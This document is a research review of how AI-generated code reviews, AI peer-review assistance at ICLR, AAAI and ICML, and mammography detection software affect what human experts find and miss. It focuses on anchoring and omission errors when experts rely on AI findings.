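The best AI reviewer listed 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The human reviewers had caught 55% of the bugs that the AI found and 36% of those it missed. If the link between human and AI detection was equally strong in the GPT-4 experiment, the expected total falls from 71% to about 66%.

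*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 447 comments in which human reviewers suggested an improvement with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT's reviews contained only 10% of the human suggestions. They also raised many issues that the human reviewers had not mentioned, and about 40% of these were meaningful. Reviewers who relied on ChatGPT instead of searching for themselves would therefore have missed most of the improvements they suggested. The comparison cannot show whether the issues ChatGPT missed were harder than average, because nobody knew how many issues the code contained.

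The experiment was also small. For an issue that unaided reviewers find half the time, the standard error in the researchers' model implies a 95% range of roughly 33% to 66% for reviewers with GPT-4's review. The 71% from independent search is outside this range, but 66% is at its edge and 58% is well inside. Since the average program had four planted issues, even the gap between 71% and 50% is less than one issue per review.

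GPT-4's reviews probably reduced the number of other planted issues that people found, but a moderate reduction cannot be distinguished from none. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to measure how often unaided reviewers found the issues that GPT-4 missed, instead of assuming how difficult those issues were to find.

### Severity, time and confidence

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's reviews reported about four more issues per program than unaided reviewers, but didn't find more of the planted ones. Two developers from outside the study rated issues for severity from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The two raters' overall agreement was only modest, though they gave opposite ratings to just 5% of the issues.

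In one low-severity comment, GPT-4 suggested adding explanations to a method that was already easy to understand. Yet it missed a serious planted bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Such a bug is especially dangerous in scientific code because the program still runs and produces a plausible number.

Meta's AI code reviewer had a similar weakness. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) classified 2,000 of its comments. Compared with human reviewers, it commented too much on style and best practices and too little on correctness, security and performance.

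The researchers built a tool called Spotlight, which picks out the few regions of a change that most need human attention. It scored 2.4 times as high as the existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed a comment at all. But the tool deliberately steers reviewers, so its effect depends heavily on what they do with the regions it leaves out. The benchmark did not measure this because it involved no human readers.

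Tufano and colleagues found no time savings. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without aid, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete review, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Developers had to read and check the supplied comments. Those given the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started from scratch.

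If GPT-4's reviews made people miss issues, it may be because they spent time checking GPT-4's list of issues that they would otherwise have spent searching the code themselves. They probably didn't cut their work short. Focusing on the list is closer to anchoring than to the complacency that psychologists found in cockpit tasks, and urging reviewers to work harder may do little to prevent it.

The supplied reviews did not make developers significantly more confident either. This is some evidence against the worry that audit reports make readers overconfident, but it also shows that confidence depended little on what the reviewers had found. Developers with the complete review usually reported every planted issue and unaided developers reported about half, yet the two groups' average confidence differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A scientist's feeling of having checked a project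 thoroughly may be no better a guide to how many of its problems they found.

### What current AI reviewers catch and miss

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the reviews in the experiment came from a single prompt. Current AI reviewers can search the whole project and run code. On CRBugBench, the best model from February 2026 listed 47.7% of the bugs among its top five findings, and the best from July listed 71.9%. A review by the July model took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

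This improvement affects whether relying on an AI review reduces the number of bugs found. GPT-4 found fewer planted issues than an unaided developer did, so if developers searched less because they had its review, the issues they missed could cancel out its contribution. CRBugBench was designed so that human reviewers had caught exactly half of its bugs, and someone who only copied the best AI reviewer's findings would catch more than they did.

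Yang and colleagues calculate that the AI and human reviewers together would catch 82.1%, but the human reviewers had worked without the AI's findings. If reading those findings first had made them catch only a third as many of the bugs that the AI missed, the total would be about 75%. The team might never notice the loss of seven percentage points, because its reviews would still be far better than before.

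The benchmark counts only whether an AI reviewer found the known bug. It does not measure how many of the other findings were false alarms, so it cannot show how much work a human would have to do to sort through those findings.

AI reviewers did worse on changes that were large, mixed several kinds of files, or were meant to fix an earlier bug. They were also less likely to catch minor bugs and usability problems. Missing context was the biggest obstacle. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files, the project, or how the program behaves when it runs.

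Such hidden bugs were more common in two large private repositories at one company, where only 22.8% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. At a company, colleagues who know the project can supply some of the missing context. Scientists supervising AI-generated research usually know the subject but have never worked with the code, so they may be less able to supply that context.

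Human reviewers were better than the AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This suggests that people reviewing research audits might be most useful when they look for problems with design and purpose. But that is an inference from software, and the benchmark includes no scientific judgements, such as whether a control group is suitable.

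Across six leading models, the AI reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. So in many runs, a human would have seen a comment on the faulty file about something other than the bug.

Some failures occurred because the models relied on what developers had written about the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what it was supposed to do. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, the best model treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

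The same mistake is easy to make with AI-generated research, because the system that writes the code often also writes the comments and the paper. An auditor that accepts a wrong description of the analysis may not flag the problem. A scientist who then checks the paper against the comments will find that they agree. AI reviewers could avoid some of these errors by running the code, but they did so in only 8% of their steps on CRBugBench.

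### How reviewers use AI comments at work

Developers on real projects have sometimes accepted far fewer AI comments than the developers in the experiment did. *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-week test of an assistant, RevMate, with 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. RevMate used GPT-4o to suggest comments, which reviewers could accept as part of their own reviews.

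Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the machine-written suggestions at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% and 20.5%, respectively, as useful tips but not comments they wanted to make. They spent a median of 43 seconds per change dealing with the suggestions.

Different defaults may partly explain the contrast with the 89% in the experiment. There, GPT-4's comments were already in the draft and stayed unless the developer deleted them, while RevMate's suggestions entered a review only if someone accepted them. RevMate's users were also reviewing real changes for colleagues, who would have to deal with every comment. The models and the code differed too, so the two studies cannot show which difference matters most. It would be worth testing whether scientists reading audit reports accept fewer wrong flags when they must confirm each one.

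Reviewers accepted about 5% of claims that the code did something wrong, compared with about 18% of suggestions for restructuring it. These low rates look like the opposite of automation bias, but nobody knew how many suggestions were correct, and some of the rejected ones may have pointed to real bugs.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher rate of acceptance at the home-appliance maker Beko. The study covered 4,335 pull requests in three projects, 1,568 of them from after the company introduced a GPT-4 review bot. Developers labelled 73.8% of the bot's comments "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion.

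This figure describes the people who wrote the code, not its reviewers. A company rule required the code's authors to label every comment, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "resolved" when another label was correct.

The number of human comments is more relevant to whether reviewers searched less. It fell from an average of 0.31 per pull request before the bot to 0.28 afterwards, which was not a statistically significant change. The average conceals large differences between projects:

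| | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Time to close a pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14, then 0.29 | 2 h 48 min, then 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 0.37, then 0.08 | 6 h 6 min, then 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 0.50, then 0.49 | 20 h 22 min, then 30 h 51 min |

In Project 2, reviewers made far fewer comments and pull requests closed in half the time. Reviewers may have left the work to the bot, or pull request authors may have fixed the bot's findings before a colleague looked, leaving less to comment on. In Project 1, human comments doubled. The study had no comparison group and did not count the bugs that reviewers missed, so its data can't show whether reviewing became more or less careful.

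### What developers say about relying on AI reviews

One of the 22 developers who answered a survey at Beko worried that AI comments would make reviewers stop looking for problems, because they would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". This describes an omission error, but it is one person's prediction about colleagues, and the Beko data do not show whether it came true.

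*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of an AI assistant with ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar. One version presented a summary and possible problems before the reviewer began. The other produced nothing until the reviewer asked a question, partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that supplied comments influence where people look. Each participant reviewed two pull requests, one with each version.

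Participants generally preferred the AI to review first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask the AI questions when they already knew the code well. One participant expected to be "colored" by the AI's suggestions and to miss something else while concentrating on them. They suggested starting with only a summary from the AI, then looking for issues alone and asking it for more afterwards. Tufano and colleagues also recommend leaving the AI's findings until after the manual review.

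The preference is understandable, but people most wanted the AI's opinion in advance when they knew the code least, which is also when they were least able to judge whether the opinion was right or complete. Scientists who oversee AI-generated research are often in this position. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues asked participants about their experiences but did not measure how many problems they found with each version, so it is unclear whether the preferred version works better.

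Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found similar worries in a much larger study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Developers worried about relying too much on AI, and those who used it for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees who trusted AI to catch low-level defects were more comfortable leaving those to it. This kind of deliberate division of labour may be the best use of a reviewer's time, so it is not necessarily automation bias. But it may leave nobody looking for the low-level bugs that the AI misses, such as the wrong number base in the converter.

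### Where reviewers look and what they say they do

Reviewers can also describe their own behaviour inaccurately, as an eye-tracking experiment showed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. Some segments carried a label saying that an AI tool had written them, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all the code. Some participants saw a given segment with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

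Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. The effect was negligible for very short segments and largest for a complex 25-line segment, where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the label did not change the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness. Shorter movements suggest line-by-line reading, and longer ones suggest scanning or skipping.

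Many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely. Another 20 of the 32 reported that the label had not changed how they reviewed, yet they also tended to look briefly at the labelled segments or the prompts. Developer surveys are therefore useful for learning what developers worry about, but much less useful for establishing whether an AI review changed how they check code.

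The label identified who wrote the code, whereas a flag in an audit report points to a problem. The result still shows that marking part of a file can draw attention to it even when the code is the same. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. Their comparison also covered only the segments that could carry a label, so it did not measure whether the extra seconds were taken from the rest of the file, which matters most for omission errors.

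## AI assistance for peer reviewers at ICLR, AAAI and ICML

Peer review is more like judging AI-generated research than code review is, because a peer reviewer decides whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. At a large AI conference, several reviewers read each submission, and each writes a report and gives the paper a score. An area chair weighs the reports and recommends whether to accept the paper. Submissions have grown so quickly that the leading conferences ICLR, AAAI and ICML have each tried some form of help from language models.

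| | What the AI produced | When reviewers saw it | What the organisers randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Comments on the reviewer's own review | About an hour after submitting the review | Which reviews received comments |
| AAAI-26 | A full review of every paper | After submitting their own review | Nothing |
| ICML 2026 | Whatever the reviewer asked a language model for | At any time | Whether the rules allowed limited use or none |

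None of the three conferences gave reviewers a list of AI findings before the reviewers had formed their own view. The trials therefore provide less evidence about anchoring and omission errors than their size suggests.

### Comments on finished reviews at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR, which received 11,603 submissions that year. The researchers wanted to reduce the number of reviews with little useful content, so they built an AI agent that looked for three common kinds of problem in reviews. About an hour after a reviewer in the treatment group submitted a review, the agent posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments and could ignore them. The agent commented on more than 20,000 reviews.

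Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), who later ran the ICML experiment, report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revisions made reviews longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had received comments found them more informative.

The 27% doesn't measure automation bias, because following a correct comment is sensible. The other 73% may have ignored good advice, so that figure doesn't show that reviewers resisted bad advice. A review rated "more informative" is also not necessarily more accurate. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at another conference in which people gave higher quality ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

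The timing at ICLR has an advantage, because reviewers had already searched the paper and written their reviews, so the AI's comments could not affect where they first looked. A late report should therefore leave *h*, the share of the auditor's missed errors that the human finds, as high as it would have been without the report. But the auditor's findings are wasted if the reviewer has lost interest by the time the report arrives.

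### Full AI reviews at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system at AAAI-26 reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review. This took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The system used GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages, covering its main argument, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

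According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, human reviewers could not read the AI review before submitting their own. In the first of two phases, each paper received two human reviews and the AI review. If the committee rejected the paper at that point, its reviewers saw the AI review only along with the decision. If the paper went forward, more reviewers joined, and all of them saw the AI review only when the authors began responding to it. They could then change their own reviews and scores, but AAAI told them not to copy points from anyone else's review.

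Senior committee members and area chairs, who recommended which papers to accept, could read the AI review as soon as it was ready, possibly before the human reviews arrived. Their position was much more like that of a scientist who receives an audit report. But every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the AI reviews changed their recommendations.

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. Authors supplied 3,075, reviewers 2,184, and senior committee members and area chairs 575. On average, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

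Reviewers and committee members were also asked how the AI reviews compared with what a human would find:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed the respondent's evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

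The first two results suggest that humans and the AI often noticed different things, which is a good reason to use both. But respondents could only report omissions they knew about, so the survey could not reveal errors that the AI and every human missed.

The low figure for changed evaluations does not necessarily show that people kept their independence, because about 91% of the responses about AI reviews in this group came from ordinary reviewers, who had formed their opinions before seeing the AI's. Senior committee members and area chairs, who could have read the AI review first, supplied only 129 of the 1,434 responses. People also received the survey when the reviews became available to them, so those whose papers had gone forward may have answered before the discussion that could have changed their minds.

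Biswas and colleagues also tested how many errors the system would catch. They used a language model to introduce 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, each error into a single copy. The final AI review identified 63.9% of these errors, compared with 42.9% for a review from a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness, but only 45% of those concerning the work's significance.

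For significance, the specialised stage identified 53% of the errors, but the final review omitted some of them. A reader may therefore be wrong to assume that the auditor saw no problem in an unflagged part, since it may have found one and left it out while editing the report. A scientist with access to the auditor's intermediate notes could look for such findings, but the AAAI reviewers received only the final version.

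### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

Kim, Deng and colleagues worked with the organisers of ICML 2026 to test two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned them at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model of their choice to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written, but not to judge the paper's quality, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions for the review, or write the review itself.

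The researchers randomised both papers and reviewers. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept the permissive policy and moved a random tenth (1,686) to the conservative one. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy, although some of their reviewers worked under the conservative one.

The researchers selected reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They randomly assigned 1,008 of these reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper, which kept differences between papers from affecting the result.

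| | Papers under conservative policy | Papers under permissive policy | Permissive minus conservative, reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

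Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer when the researchers randomised papers and 5.5% longer when they randomised reviewers. Scores, confidence and acceptance rates barely differed. Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher for quality, but adjusting for review length halved the gap, and there was no gap between reviewers of the same paper under different policies.

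Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy (165 of 732) reported using a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% (155 of 425) reported at least one forbidden use. About 24% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. (These groups overlap.)

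The policies changed what reviewers did. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The difference is much smaller than it would have been if everyone in one group had used a language model and nobody in the other had.

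### Equal scores and undetected errors

The small difference in use makes the null result on scores less precise than it looks. For reviewers of the same paper, the 95% interval for the difference in score runs from −0.067 to 0.071. If the policy changed AI use for only 13 in every 100 reviewers, as the Pangram results suggest, the average effect on those 13 could be as large as half a point in either direction on a six-point scale.

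The survey suggests a much larger difference in use, with 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reporting some use, compared with 22.5% under the conservative policy. Based on those figures, the effect on average scores could be at most about a tenth of a point. The survey covers every kind of use, including help with reading, while Pangram detects only AI-written text. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that using a language model in some way has little effect on average scores, but much weaker evidence about the effect of having one write the review.

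A more serious limitation is that the permissive policy banned the kind of help an audit report provides. A scientist with such a report starts with a list of alleged faults, while a reviewer who followed ICML's rules had to find the faults alone. Some reviewers broke this rule, but the experiment did not randomise who did, so comparing them with the others would not show how the AI's criticisms affected their judgement.

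The outcomes would be poor measures of automation bias. Nobody knew which errors the submissions contained, so the researchers could not count how many the reviewers found. Scores could also hide the bias. One reviewer may accept a model's fluent explanation of a flawed method and give the paper a 4 instead of a 2, while another accepts a false alarm and gives a sound paper a 2 instead of a 4. Both papers would then have the wrong score, but the average and spread of scores would stay the same.

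It is reasonable to read the result more favourably, as a sign that limited help with reading and writing may leave reviewers' judgement intact. Among reviewers who used a language model, 74% had it edit or polish their text, 67% used it to understand the paper and 38% to review related work. Scores should have risen under the permissive policy if AI explanations had generally persuaded reviewers to trust the authors, and fallen if the models had mostly supplied extra objections. Neither happened, and area chairs did not consider the reviews worse.

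That is probably the best interpretation for the kinds of use that ICML allowed. It also suggests that, in audits, asking a model to explain unfamiliar code may carry less risk of anchoring than asking it what is wrong with the code. But the explanation could still leave out the faulty step, and the ICML data cannot show how often that happened.

A future experiment could plant errors in papers, but it would need a great many reviews. In an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference, which Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. When reviewers find so few flaws, an AI report could hardly reduce the number further. The DiscoveryAgent trial had the same problem.

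### What ICML reviewers reported about checking AI output

Most reviewers who had used a language model believed they had been careful. Of the 656 who answered the question, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". In addition, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Yet 76.3% also said the model had saved them time.

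These answers can be consistent, because checking a polished paragraph takes less time than writing one. Checking an alleged flaw in a proof may take longer than the model saved. The survey question did not distinguish between these tasks, so we can't take 83.7% as the rate at which reviewers would verify the findings in an audit report. Kim, Deng and colleagues also warn that the answers are self-reports, and they did not observe reviewers checking model output. People can misjudge how careful they are, as the eye-tracking experiment with code reviewers showed.

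In the survey, 57.2% of reviewers who used a language model said it had increased their confidence in their evaluations, and only 3.8% said it had reduced it. But in the experiment, average confidence was almost identical under the two policies. The difference may be due to the survey respondents being volunteers, or to the confidence score on a review form mostly reflecting how well the reviewer knows the subject. Reviewers may also have been wrong about how the model affected their confidence.

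Some respondents described something like automation bias in themselves. One admitted to having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and another felt that they did not completely own their review. Nobody checked whether the original judgements were better than the changed ones, so it is unclear whether the changes were mistakes.

### Wrong points from AI reviewers

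How an AI's criticisms would affect a reviewer who started from them depends partly on how good they are. The most detailed study of this so far is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The human reviews were those the journals had published. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early versions of the papers as the human reviewers. The models could read the supplementary files and any submitted code, and each could raise up to five points per paper.

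The scientists judged whether each point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance. For points of at least marginal significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct points | Points that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
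| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their points was useful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewers, because the scientists picked the best human for each paper after reading the reviews. Limiting the AI reviewers to five points may have helped them, since human reviewers could also list minor requests.

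For someone who starts from an AI review, the important figure is the 14% to 18% of points that were wrong or unclear. If the errors were independent, a list of five points would have a 52% to 63% chance of containing at least one that is wrong. A reviewer who accepted the whole list without checking would then make a commission error more often than not, even though each point is probably right.

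In 37 comments, the scientists complained that an AI reviewer had claimed something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction and gave an equation for it. A reviewer who had read the methods section would reject this point immediately, but one who started from the AI's list might look in the place the AI mentioned, find no correction there and agree.

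The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The detail was indeed absent, but a specialist explained that the collaboration at CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Looking up the facts would have made this criticism seem stronger, and only knowledge of the field could show that it was misplaced here. (Whether physicists *should* publish more is another question.)

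When two specialist scientists judged the same 908 points, they gave the same verdict on correctness for 86%. Their disagreement on the other 14% limits how precisely anyone can measure commission errors in peer review, because another expert would also accept some of the points that a reviewer "wrongly" accepts.

The scientists praised the AI reviewers for their statistical scrutiny and for reading submitted code. One said they did not regularly inspect code because it took too much time. An audit report on code is very useful to such a reviewer, but code is also where they are least likely to check a flag or notice that one is missing.

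### Overlapping points from AI reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also compared the points that different reviewers raised about the same paper. They counted two points as similar if both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. Another language model did most of the matching, after its labels agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set. The researchers corrected their estimates for the model's errors.

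On average, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, while a second human reviewer raised about 26%. Of the AI reviewers' points, 26% were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of these new points were correct.

The danger is that reviewers treat such a list as complete. A reviewer who checked only one AI's points would miss nearly three-quarters of the criticisms a human typically raises. Of the human points that the scientists had judged correct, significant and well evidenced, one AI raised 36% and all three together raised 59%.

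For 83% of the points human reviewers raised, at least one of the three AI reviewers criticized the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism for only 46%. A reader following the AI's points would therefore often look at the figure or section that a human had criticized, while looking for a different problem. They might notice the human's problem too, or they might resolve the AI's objection and move on, believing they had dealt with that part of the paper. The AI code reviewers on CRBugBench had a similar weakness, often commenting on a faulty file without identifying its bug.

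Anchoring can make a reviewer's coverage look better than it is, because a record of which sections the reviewer opened would look thorough even if they searched each one for only one particular fault. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cannot say whether thorough or narrow searches are more common among reviewers who see an AI's points, because their human reviewers never saw them.

AI reviewers also agreed with each other much more than humans did. When one point from each of two reviews was paired, about 21% of the pairs were similar for AI reviews, compared with about 3% for human reviews. Part of this gap arises because AI reviews averaged 4.2 points and human reviews 8.8, and longer lists produce many more pairs that cannot match. If two AI reviews overlapped only as much as two human reviews do, a rough calculation suggests that about 6% of their pairs would be similar, well below the actual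 21%.

An extra AI reviewer adds less when it misses the same points as the others. Each of the three models alone raised 27% of the points human reviewers made. If their misses had been independent, together they should have raised about 61%, but they raised 46%. A scientist who commissions audit reports from three different models will probably find more errors than with one, but agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

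The same problem can arise among human reviewers. If three reviewers each start from an AI's list, an area chair may see them raise the same objection and conclude that it is important. The reviewers may also overlook the same things, which discussion among them would not reveal.

Submitted reviews provide similar but less clear evidence. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared the text of 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detector had classified about 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Across different papers, the flagged reviews were slightly more alike than the others (0.486 against 0.467 on a measure of textual similarity). This measure reflects phrasing as well as content, so it shows less about shared blind spots than a comparison of individual criticisms does.

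At the journal *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) counted words associated with different topics in 10,389 reviews and found that the heavily AI-written ones focused more on theory and less on data. People who let an AI write their reviews may differ from those who don't, so the AI may not be the whole cause. Research auditors would want the opposite emphasis, since a mistake in the data can invalidate a good theory section.

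### Experiments on who sees the AI's findings

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned peer reviewers to read an AI's findings before reviewing a paper and then counted the errors they found. The closest design is an experiment at the 2026 NeurIPS conference, which planned to assign each participating reviewer, separately for each paper, to work without AI, to have an open-ended conversation with a language model, or to have one with more structured guidance. Area chairs would rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

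The organisers also planned to log every exchange with the model, a major improvement on ICML, where the researchers had to infer AI use from surveys and the text of reviews. The logs could show whether a reviewer asked for a list of weaknesses straight away or first raised a suspicion of their own, and whether the model's points then appeared in the review. But reviewers would choose what to ask and when, so the experiment would not randomise whether they saw AI findings first. Area chairs' ratings also cannot reveal errors that both the reviewer and the area chair missed.

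Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, proposes that journals randomly vary how many of a paper's reviewers receive an AI assessment and then compare how much the reviewers disagree. This doesn't require knowing the paper's true quality. Gans argues that giving the assessment to only one of two reviewers can be better than giving it to both, because the other reviewer still investigates independently. A research group could similarly ask one scientist to check a project without reading the audit report.

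Gans also identifies a weakness in showing the AI's report only at the end. Reviewers who know in advance what the AI will check may spend their time on something else. This could have happened at AAAI. Its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) said that the system would check equations, pseudocode, figures and results, and the reviewer instructions said that every paper would receive an AI review. A busy reviewer might reasonably have left the equations to the AI and concentrated on whether the idea was new. Errors the AI missed in the equations would then be more likely to survive, even though the reviewer had not seen the AI's report.

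Withholding the report is nevertheless becoming a common precaution. The organisers of Alignment journal plan to give reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, "to avoid anchoring". A late report keeps their first search independent, but it helps to correct the paper only if they read it and are willing to change their minds, and they may be reluctant to reopen work they have finished.

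## Radiologists and the cancers that software left unmarked

The conference trials could not show how many errors reviewers missed, because nobody knew which errors the papers contained. In breast-cancer screening, a biopsy or a later screening usually shows which women had cancer, so researchers can identify the cancers that software failed to mark and count how many of them radiologists found with and without its help. Mammography therefore offers the most direct measurements of how a missing flag affects experts.

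### How readers use the marks

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. A trained reader, most often a radiologist, decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Detection software analyses the same images and marks regions that might contain a tumour. Older programs, called computer-aided detection (CAD), show only the marks. Newer AI systems also score how suspicious each region is, and some rate the whole examination.

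The software is supposed to add to the radiologist's own search. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, explains that US rules require radiologists to interpret the images before they see the software's marks, and forbid them to drop a suspicious finding because the software did not mark it. Most of the marks are false alarms. In one study the review cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

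An examination with no marks is equivalent to a clean audit report. Screening researchers call the share of cancers found "sensitivity" because "recall" in their field means calling a woman back. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not call back.

### Cancers that CAD missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up a British trial of ImageChecker, a CAD program. In that trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the program, and it made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. But the program missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers behaved when it missed one.

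The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had marked the cancer correctly in ten of those 30, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in the other nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the cases with the program's marks. They did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to examine the same cases without marks, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

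| | Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, at least one mark | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases explains only part of the poor result. On the 20 cancers that the program missed, readers without CAD made the right decision about 57% of the time and readers with CAD about 39%. These rates correspond to *h* in the discussion of combined coverage. The wrong decisions were omission errors. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images. On the other unmarked cancers, readers were right 54% of the time without CAD and 33% with it.

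The researchers added the second group later and could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. Readers with CAD called back fewer women of every kind, including those whose cancers the program had marked correctly, so they may have been less inclined to call women back to begin with. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects such a difference, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and for only about four of the 13 points on cancers where the marks were in the wrong places.

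Examinations with no marks thus seem to have misled readers more than those with false marks. Similarly, a clean audit report may be more dangerous than one that misses the main problem but raises a few doubtful flags, if those flags keep the scientist looking.

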